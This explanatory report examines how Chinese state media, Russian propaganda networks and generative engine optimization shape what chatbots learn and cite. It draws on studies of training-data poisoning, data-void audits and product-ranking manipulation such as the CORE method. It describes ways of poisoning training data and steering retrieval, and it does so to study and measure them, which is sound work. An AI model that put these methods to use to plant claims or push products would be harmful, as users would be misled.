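Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio overstates the difference, because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

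Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten most common domains supplied about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches and included those of a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages reproduce passages of state text among other material, which probably explains how they survived deduplication, as the planted comments did in Graf and colleagues' test.

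A page can therefore match without being a propaganda article, for example when a company repeats a few official phrases. But the two collections cover only part of what the state writes. When the researchers searched a sample of the corpus for text from 7.2 million articles by Xinhua, the largest state news agency, and from transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, they found even more matches, again concentrated in documents about politics.

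### What commercial models have memorized

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could reproduce text from state-coordinated media. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. A phrase counted as memorized if changing less than 40% of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real one.

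The five models, all older versions of GPT and Claude, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rate for state phrases fell by about half.

Official Chinese is full of set phrases, and a model might complete one simply because it has only one likely ending. To check this, the researchers looked up the same openings in about 9.5 million Chinese web documents. Only 6% of the state openings always continued the same way, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so predictable wording is unlikely to explain the result.

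The researchers also tested the models on three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages. One of the best examples is a 2015 announcement by China's central bank, for which three models supplied the new interest rates in almost the original wording. Some others are weaker evidence. In a report about a rocket launch, for instance, the opening already contains most of the text that the model repeats.

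The test is good evidence that commercial models have trained on this text. It doesn't show where the text came from, which could have been any site that copied it, or whether the text affects the models' answers to ordinary questions.

### Further training on state news

For the third study, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three corpora:

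- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths
- ordinary Chinese web documents of similar length, without any that resembled state text

The researchers gave every version the same instruction tuning, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o then judged whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favorable to China. If the extra training had no effect, each would win about half the time.

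After retraining on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also made the answers more favorable, but by a smaller amount. Additional Chinese text can't fully explain the difference, because all three models were trained on it. News coverage in general can't fully explain it either, but the researchers could match the two sets of articles only by broad topics such as local politics, so the scripted articles may still mention the leadership more often.

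When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web documents answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. But in another example from the paper, the model trained on ordinary web documents also described Chinese local elections as fair and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system.

Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so 6,400 of them totaled at most 3.3 million. Graf and colleagues used a similar amount of planted text about brands, and instruction tuning removed most of its effect. The state text had two advantages. The model was trained on it alone just before tuning, and most of the tuning was in another language. When Waight and colleagues translated the tuning examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank.

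One of the paper's referees objected that commercial developers mix state text with neutral and critical text, so a model trained almost entirely on propaganda in its final stage of training is a poor guide to theirs. The researchers replied that state text is a large part of what the web corpus contains about Chinese leaders and institutions, but agreed that the experiment only demonstrates a plausible mechanism. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

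### The same question in Chinese and English

The scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, and it had some effect in English. If commercial models learned from state text in the same way, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in other languages.

In the fourth study, the researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so nine human raters could compare the two without knowing which was the original. On average, 75.3% of the raters chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers then repeated the test with a larger set of questions and with language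 models as judges.

| Model tested | Judge | Chinese answer more favorable to China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nine people | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model had the wider gap. Several of the models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

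These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favorable, not by how much, so a slightly less critical answer counts the same as one full of praise. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, developed by a Chinese company, was more favorable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions. A government with power over a model's developer can apparently influence the model far more reliably than a government that only influences its training text.

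The fifth study used questions that people had really asked instead of ones written by the researchers. It took 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the answers differed by language in the same way. The researchers estimate, however, that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the collection concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of a small sample of these, users asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and in about 30% they asked for information or an opinion.

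### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study compared 37 countries, not including China, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the answers in the national language tended to be more favorable to those in power than those in English. In countries with a free press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

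Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) reports that the researchers found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries. This matters because the companies had retired essentially every model in the original paper by the time that paper appeared.

A comparison between countries cannot establish a cause, because press freedom is correlated with many other things, including how much independent text exists in a language. The differences were also much smaller for questions about individual leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, especially with the Claude models.

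Official text can have this effect even when it isn't propaganda. Waight and colleagues also asked models in many languages at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The most common answer in any language was the American schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own schedule in an estimated 8% of cases if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and in about 17% if 98% did. A health ministry has more influence on a model's answers in a language when few other countries publish in it.

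### Sincere opinion, censorship and other explanations

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English. The third study partly supports this explanation, since ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favorable. But scripted news had a stronger effect, which suggests that the state's text has an additional influence. The comparison between countries is also evidence against the idea that people generally favor their own government, because that preference should appear in countries with a free press too.

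Neither result shows how much of the gap between Chinese and English in commercial models comes from sincere opinion. Sincere opinion can also be a product of state control, since someone who has read the official line for years may repeat it sincerely.

Censorship is a different kind of explanation because it works by removing competing text. Suppose that 60 of 100 passages about a government are favorable and 40 are critical. To raise the favorable share to 80%, a flooder has to add 100 favorable passages:

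$\frac{60+100}{100+100} = 0.8$

A censor can do the same by deleting 25 critical ones:

$\frac{60}{100-25} = 0.8$

Deleting all 40 raises the share to 100%, which no amount of added text can do. Censorship also leaves nothing in the corpus for a filter to find.

Waight and colleagues treat censorship as part of state media control, so its effects are consistent with their main claim, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of planted text. The third study shows that adding text can be enough to have an effect in a small model, but the tests of commercial models cannot separate the effects of added text from those of missing text. Even the ordinary web documents in the third study came from a censored internet and may have been more favorable for that reason.

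To check whether answers in English are unusually harsh on unfree countries, the researchers also repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. When they asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, they mostly did not find the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that models are just more polite in some languages.

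Differences in post-training are harder to rule out. If developers train their models to give balanced political answers mainly in English, the models may keep more of what they learned from state text in other languages. The weaker effect after tuning in Chinese is consistent with this. State text would still be one cause of the gap, but the gap would exaggerate how much the text influences a model's English answers.

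### A state press compared with a covert network

Waight and colleagues think that the influence so far has been unintentional, and Good Authority says there is no evidence that governments tried to change language models' output in the past. China's state press was therefore probably not flooding the web in order to shape what models learn. But it still put one party's claims, in the same few phrases, on a great many sites that appear unrelated, which is much of what a deliberate flooder would want.

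A state press can shape what language models learn without publishing more than a covert network, because other people repeat its language. The 7.2 million Xinhua articles cover 11 years, or about 660,000 a year, while the American Sunlight Project's estimate for the Pravda network is more than five times as high. But the Chinese government can order newspapers to print a text, and officials, companies and ordinary writers then adopt its language. Hardly anyone reads the Pravda sites, so few people are likely to copy from them.

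State newspapers also have steady funding and often no paywall, so crawlers can collect their articles. Many independent newspapers depend on subscriptions, and some, including *The New York Times*, have sued AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. A covert network can also keep its sites open, but it cannot remove what others have published.

A state's power to censor mostly ends at its border. If few people elsewhere write in the country's language, much of the influence stays within the country too. A covert network can publish in any language, but its articles in English or French compete with a large body of text that its sponsor cannot censor.

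## Data voids, and what audits of chatbots show

A covert network that publishes in English faces little competition on subjects that few other people have written about. One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 inhabitants. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) searched for it on Bing and Google. Both reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page held little besides weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every American town. A new website with some basic search optimization could have appeared alongside them.

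Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, and boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, use "data void" to mean a search term for which relevant material is scarce, absent or "deeply problematic". Most voids do no harm because hardly anyone searches for those terms. A void becomes dangerous when something prompts people to search for the term, such as a news event, a remark on talk radio, or a campaign that has already published the answer it wants them to find.

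### Kinds of void

Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, was a data void until a gunman attacked its church in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit tied the town's name to "Antifa" so that early searchers would blame the left. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages truncated the headline to the part that blamed Antifa.

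The 2019 edition of *Data voids* classes this as a breaking-news void, which ordinary reporting eventually fills. It lists four other kinds:

- Strategic new terms: manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages around it, and then try to get the news media to repeat it.
- Outdated terms: writers have stopped using a phrase that people still search for.
- Fragmented concepts: each political camp has its own words for the same thing, so searchers find only one camp's pages.
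- Problematic queries: a phrase has long led to false or hateful pages, and nobody has published anything better.

"Black on white crime" was a problematic search query because only people in white supremacist circles made websites using the phrase. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for it had changed his life. News coverage of the murders improved the search results, and white nationalists moved to a new phrase.

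The 2018 edition also described voids that nobody exploits, so a void is not in itself a sign of manipulation. For example, an image search for "CEO" returned dozens of white men, partly because stock-photo companies labeled few pictures of other people that way.

### Why a chatbot is exposed to voids

A chatbot that searches the web writes its answer from a handful of pages. Suppose that 20 planted pages and $h$ honest pages match a query equally well, and that the search system picks five of them at random. The expected number of planted pages among the five is

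$5 \times \frac{20}{20+h}$

With 2,000 honest pages, the average number of planted pages retrieved per answer is 0.05, so nearly all answers would involve none. With five honest pages the average is 4, and with no honest pages it is 5. Real search systems rank pages instead of picking them at random, and may well rank an established newspaper above a new website, but this can't help if no newspaper has covered the question.

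Search engines have the same problem, and their users rarely look far either. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led to the second page of results. But someone reading a page of results can at least notice that it contains only directories and unfamiliar sites. A chatbot turns those pages into a few fluent paragraphs, which may read much like an answer based on fifty newspapers.

A model often can't check a story about last week against what it learned in training, because the story is newer than the training data. There may also be no page that contradicts the story. For example, newspapers seldom report that an army hasn't taken a village unless somebody has already claimed that it has.

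### Voids that somebody makes

The void around Harrold-Oklaunion existed before anyone thought of exploiting it. A campaign can also create a void by inventing an event, a person or a term. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported the death of Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish pilot said to be training Ukrainians to fly F-16s. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that the name had previously appeared online only in reference to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Several chatbots, including Meta's, repeated the story as fact.

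New terms and made-up products can also create data voids. Conspiracy theorists on internet forums invented the label "crisis actors" for the survivors and bereaved parents of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. The label reached national news six years later, after another shooting, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom (2019). Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a nonexistent wristband that two AI models ranked highly after about ten fake articles appeared.

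Reliable publishers can fill an existing void in advance, for instance by writing about a small town before anything happens there. They couldn't do this for Jepp Hansen because they didn't know the name until the lie was published, and the Danish military could only deny the story afterwards.

People don't look up a story they have never heard of, so whoever invents one has to get them to ask about it. Social media can do this, because someone who sees a shocking post may well ask a chatbot whether it is true, using the post's wording as the query. In October 2026, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the falsehoods. Plenty of people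 had written about Talarico, but not about the invented misconduct, so even a well-covered subject can contain data voids.

### The dispute over grooming

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit did more than any other audit to spread the idea that Russia had groomed chatbots. NewsGuard's analysts tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation, and 18.2% were inconclusive.

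*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, that it chose obscure prompts meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and that it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. According to *Haversack of RAG*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of such audits, NewsGuard confirmed to reporters at the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it wrote its prompts so that a chatbot needed only to agree with the falsehood in the question.

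The objection about secrecy is sound, because outsiders can't repeat a test without the questions. The objection about scoring is only partly right. NewsGuard counted outright debunkings separately, so the 33.5% can't include them, but it may include answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. NewsGuard's 2024 audit, which covered a different set of Russian sites, did count such answers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, that audit's published rate of 31.75% combined 152 plain repetitions with 29 that the analysts labeled as cautious, out of 570 answers. Without the cautious ones, the rate would have been 26.7%.

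Leading questions are a fair test of whether a chatbot gives in to a user who already believes something, but they don't show how often ordinary users see false claims. NewsGuard reported in 2024 that chatbots repeated falsehoods even in reply to neutral questions. However, a rate that combines the two kinds of question depends on how many there are of each. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI companies a service for blocking such claims.

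A more basic difficulty is that the Pravda network copies its claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeated one may have found it on another site.

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard. Another three concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and the remaining five closely followed Pravda stories too detailed for anyone to have debunked.

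Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The chatbot used the Pravda link to support the falsehood in just four of those 34, so most of the false answers came without one. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports", and only one identified it as a source of disinformation.

All 34 citations came in reply to narrow prompts, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the ones modeled on Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none, though they would have produced about eight if the citations had been spread evenly over all 13 prompts. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because nothing better was available, and that there is little evidence of grooming.

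The overall rates are low, but they differ widely between chatbots. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which must have cited the network in roughly three in ten of its 104 answers. Gemini cited it rarely, if ever, but supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. Re:Baltica's *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025) nevertheless ranks Gemini the cleanest of five chatbots, because it judged them by their sources.

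The sample is also smaller than it seems. For most of the chatbots, only 3% or 4% of repeated answers differed, so the eight sessions with each chatbot were far from eight independent tests. Thirteen prompts and four chatbots make only 52 distinct combinations. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary. It shows that the choice of question matters a great deal, but it doesn't establish a rate for chatbots in general.

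Alena Radina, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, tried some of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot and got no Pravda citations. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Radina describes the test as anecdotal (UTS, 2025). She also ran it months after the audit, by which time NewsGuard had found that some chatbots no longer cited the network's sites.

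### The village of Volnoye

Unlike an audit of ordinary questions, the Global Disinformation Index's October 2026 audit asked only about data voids. Its researchers looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and that mainstream outlets had covered little or not at all. They turned these claims into questions for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and examined 128 answers from each model about false or contested claims.

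One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. Russia's Ministry of Defense had announced in July that it had. The Global Disinformation Index says Russia never took the village, and that this is why no mainstream outlet had reported its capture.

In one answer, Mistral said that Russia had taken the village and cited the ministry without any caveat. Over eight attempts, its answers fell into four groups. Some stated the capture as fact, some attributed it to the ministry without comment, and some attributed it but warned that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains. Others said there was no evidence for it and pointed out that the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank that tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements. This last group shows that a chatbot can sometimes answer well despite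 a data void. If a source reliably lists captured villages, a village's absence from the list is evidence that it has not been captured.

Claude also repeated the claim, but attributed it to the ministry. It told the user that every report it had found came from Sputnik and TASS, Russian state outlets that were quoting the ministry directly, and that it could find no independent confirmation.

Both models repeated the Kremlin-aligned claim in about 70% of the answers. They differed in what they did next:

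| Share of answers that repeated a claim | Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged or contradicted the claim | 60% | 20% |
| Presented the claim as true | 28% | 48% |
| Remainder | 12% | 32% |

The percentages for claims presented as true are based only on the answers that repeated a claim. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%.

These figures measure what happens when a user asks a question that falls in a data void. They don't estimate what users usually see, because the researchers picked questions on which a chatbot was likely to fail. Two current models still had serious trouble with these questions, though Claude's answers warned readers far more often.

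Volnoye is also an example of a data void that nobody had flooded. The sources in Claude's answer were the ministry and state media, which are widely known to be Russian, so the claim got into the answer without anyone posing as fifty independent publishers.

### One foundation behind many links

A July 2026 study by Demos, a British think tank, examined a case closer to flooding. It concerned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organization. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral about them in English, German and French.

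In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that a sanctioned organization was behind the material. About 52% rejected or debunked the claim. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation's article as evidence for the claim that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

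In the study's 3,000 answers, the foundation's material appeared through 437 different links on a group of sites that reinforce one another. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls this "synthetic laundering", or making one source look like many. A claim this strange falls in a data void almost by definition, since few reputable outlets would write about it. The foundation's sites seem to have filled that void with apparent corroboration.

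It is unknown how much the many links contributed, because the researchers didn't compare answers based on one copy of a claim with answers based on several, as Schuster and colleagues did with their invented tables. It is also unclear whether anyone built the sites for AI. Demos found that 98% of the pages it audited allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, and treated this as a sign of deliberate targeting. But flyingpenguin points out that a standard WordPress plugin applies this setting automatically, and that Demos' own page has it too. The 98% figure is weak evidence of targeting without the corresponding figure for ordinary websites.

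flyingpenguin also suggests that the models may simply have remembered the stories from training. That is possible for some of the answers, but the links point to search. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. OpenAI told Euronews that it had retired the model in question, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT, and Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product.

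### A Latvian election in three languages

The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), counted how often AI answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election cited sources that hostile states own or influence. The study, published through NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, covered 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's results.

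| Language of the answer | Share citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

Only 1% of the hostile citations led to the Pravda network, and nearly all the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. If each Russian-language answer with hostile citations had contained just one, and 1% of those had led to Pravda, about one in 300 of all Russian-language answers would have cited the network. The real share may be several times higher, because one answer can contain many citations, but it would still be small.

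The study deserves more weight than the others. It has about six times as many answers as Demos' study and more than six times as many as any of the rest. It covers products that people were using in late 2026, and it follows one set of them through an event that a hostile state had an obvious reason to influence. Its questions were not chosen by looking for claims on which chatbots would fail.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that the Pravda network is a major influence on what chatbots tell voters when they search the web. They don't measure the network's influence through training data. They also don't rule out that it succeeded on a few narrow questions, since an average over 18,000 answers could hide such an effect.

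Exposure to hostile sources did not rise as the election approached. If a campaign had successfully published a burst of pages before the election, exposure should have risen. A network that publishes at the same rate all year would not produce a rise either, but the 1% already shows that the best-known network of this kind mattered little. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages came mainly from how the assistants select sources.

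They also found that hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which is some evidence against the data-void explanation. If chatbots cited Russian state media because nothing else existed, the citations should cluster on subjects few people had covered, as they did in the study by Alyukov and colleagues.

There is some reason to say that a topic can be well documented in Latvian and still be a void in Russian. Much of what has been written in Russian comes from the Russian state or from media it controls, and Latvia's own Russian-language media environment made the effect stronger, according to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. But Russian text on these topics is plentiful, and the problem is that too much of it comes from one side. Golebiewski and boyd's definition does allow for material that is abundant but "deeply problematic". However, if every search with bad results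 counts as a void, then voids can't explain why the results are bad.

The Latvian results are also hard to reconcile with the data void account. Sadeghi reports tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, and attributes this to a lack of reliable text in those languages. Latvian has fewer speakers than any of those Nordic languages, yet the Latvian answers were the cleanest. Perhaps the size of a language matters less than who publishes in it. Latvia's public broadcaster and newspapers cover a Latvian election in detail, and the Russian state has few readers to gain by writing in Latvian.

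The simplest explanation for the Russian figure is that an assistant asked a question in Russian mostly searches Russian-language pages, where the state's large, well-connected sites rank highly. The same test during Sweden's 2026 election supports this. Russian-language answers cited hostile sources in 20.9% of cases, even though Sweden has no long-established Russian-language press.

An answer can cite a hostile state's sources and still be accurate. The answers were generally factual, and a chatbot that reports the Kremlin's position on Latvia ought to cite the Kremlin. But the assistants rarely told users that such sources belonged to a state, so a voter could easily mistake a state agency for an ordinary news outlet.

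Other studies have also found hostile sources or distorted answers on widely covered subjects. Samokhodskyi's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, published in January 2026, tested six models with seven questions about well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine and found that the language of the question affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Its October 2025 investigation, *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media*, found twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources for questions about peace talks, which are among the most heavily reported parts of the war, as for questions about Ukrainian refugees.

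### Why the rates differ so much

Headline failure rates for chatbots vary from 5% to a third to 70%. The studies do not contradict one another, because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

| Study | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | Supporting the claim | 5% |
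| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | about 18% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 50 claims by one foundation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims found in voids | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | A national election | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6% |

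The mix of prompts alone can produce almost any figure. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, the ten narrow prompts led to a Pravda citation in 34 of 320 answers, or 10.6%, and the three broad ones in 0 of 96. If $q$ is the share of narrow prompts, the overall rate is

$q \times 10.6\%$

Ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, which gives the overall rate of 8% that Alyukov and colleagues reported. If only one in a hundred of the questions people ask about the war is that narrow, the rate falls to about 0.1%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real share of narrow questions, and the researchers ask the companies to publish summaries of how people use their chatbots.

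Slanted wording has a similar effect. ISD asked the same chatbots neutral questions about the war and questions written with manipulative intent. According to the Odessa Journal, the chatbots cited a Russian state-attributed source slightly more than 10% of the time for the neutral questions and about 25% of the time for the manipulative ones. Some of the extra citations may be appropriate, since a user who asks for arguments in favor of Russia's position will naturally get Russian sources.

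Language made about a ninefold difference in Latvia but very little in ISD's study, where Spanish and Italian questions each led to Russian sources in 12 of 60 answers, and French and German questions each did so in 9. ISD did not test Russian, so its result doesn't conflict with the Latvian one. It suggests that the gap depends more on whether a question is in Russian than on whether it is in English. Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts, so they may have missed the most exposed users.

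The same answer can count as a success or a failure depending on how a study scores it. Claude's answer about Volnoye repeated a Russian claim, named the ministry, and said that no independent source had confirmed it. The Global Disinformation Index counts this answer among its 70%. Alyukov and colleagues would have recorded no support for disinformation, because Claude did not confirm the claim. In the Latvian study, the answer would have counted as a hostile-state citation if it linked to TASS. Other studies use a scale. In a test described by Euronews (2026), answers on 14 themes received between 1 point, for amplifying a false claim, and 5, for a balanced reply. An average on such a scale can't be converted into a percentage of false answers.

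Chatbots also change quickly. Most of the models in the 2025 studies are no longer current, and several that Demos tested were small or old when its study came out. A difference between two audits a year apart may reflect better models, better search, or only a different set of questions.

### Whether grooming and voids are rivals

Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to all sorts of prompts, but they cited it only where reliable sources were scarce.

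Twenty planted pages are unlikely to appear among the top five search results when they compete with 2,000 honest pages, but very likely to appear when they compete with only five. Even a successful flood would therefore show up mostly on narrow questions, which is the pattern the researchers found. A data void is a shortage of reliable text on a question, and a publisher can groom a chatbot by filling that void with planted pages.

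NewsGuard gives much the same explanation. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the 2025 audit, attributes the chatbots' failures to data voids, and notes that nearly all of the chatbots answered correctly about Russian troops' 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, which the world's press had covered thoroughly. The exception was DeepSeek, which repeated China's official position. Both sides of the dispute thus agree on where chatbots are weak, but they disagree about how often users ask questions in those areas and how far Russia is responsible for the wrong answers.

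Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids deliberately, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They think operators trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But bulk publication will fill some voids even if the operators aren't looking for them.

Whether the flood affected a chatbot's answer depends on what the chatbot would have found without it. For Volnoye, it would still have found TASS. Similarly, NewsGuard's audit of May 2025 found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian false claims from other unreliable sources. In such cases, the Pravda pages may have added little beyond extra copies of the claims. The Global Disinformation Index ran a small test of this by keeping 191 sites out of Claude's search results, but there were too few answers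 to show whether Claude's agreement with the claims changed.

A flood matters more when it supplies the original story, because without those pages and their copies chatbots would have nothing to repeat. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents scandals and plants them on fake local newspaper sites, spread the false story that Ukraine's president had used stolen Western aid to buy a casino hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. Searches for the names of these properties now lead to the story, and chatbots have cited the operation's own sites as sources for it.

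Reliable reporting can fill a void about a real town or village, and Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search companies work with news organizations to do this in advance. For an invented event, such as a yacht purchase, journalists can only publish a denial, and only after they learn of the story. Neither remedy would do much about the Russian-language answers in Latvia, where the assistants cited state media even though good reporting already existed.

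## Optimizing content for AI search answers

Like propagandists, companies compete for the few places in a chatbot's search results, usually on narrow questions such as which road bike to buy. Generative search optimization means writing and placing content so that AI search answers cite or recommend it. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its more common name, generative engine optimization, and tested which changes to a page work.

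### How much of an answer a page gets

On an ordinary results page, a site's visibility is its rank. An AI answer may mention one page in half a sentence and base three paragraphs on another, so Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer's text cites each page. If $S_i$ is the set of sentences that cite page $i$, $|s|$ is the number of words in a sentence, and $n$ is the number of sentences in the answer, then the page's visibility is proportional to

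$\sum_{s \in S_i} |s| \, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/n}$

The exponential factor gives less weight to later sentences, which fewer people read. After scaling, the scores of all the pages cited in an answer add up to 100%. If an answer has four equally long sentences, each citing a different page, the first page scores about 35% and the last about 17%.

For each test question, the researchers took Google's top five results and picked one at random. A language model rewrote that page in nine ways, and GPT-3.5 answered the question from the five pages.

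| Change to the page | Share of the answer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Quotations from credible sources | 27.2% | +41% |
| Statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% | +28% |
| Citations of sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | +14% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
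| Repeated keywords | 17.7% | −8% |

Adding quotations also worked best on a second measure, in which GPT-3.5 scored each citation on qualities such as relevance and how likely users were to click it. Repeating keywords, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, backfired. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, adding quotations raised a page's share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

Some of these changes alter a page's content as well as its presentation. In one of the paper's examples, the model rewriting an article about work added an unsourced claim of a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

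The main experiment also started from five pages that Google had already found. Most later studies do the same, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). These studies test whether a model will use a page it has been given, but a seller first has to get the page into the search results.

### Tests on current systems

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, put rewritten pages on a public website. They invented 80 brands and gave each brand six product pages with the same specifications and almost the same price. One page was the original, and the other five were rewrites, each made with a different published optimization method. They then asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude to rank the six pages, giving Claude the text directly and the others the web addresses.

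The most successful method, CORE, has a language model rank the products and keeps revising the added text until the promoted product rises in the ranking. If the text made no difference, each page would come first about 17% of the time.

| System | Original page ranked first | CORE's page ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 2.5% | 76.3% |
| Grok | 0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 10.0% | 66.3% |
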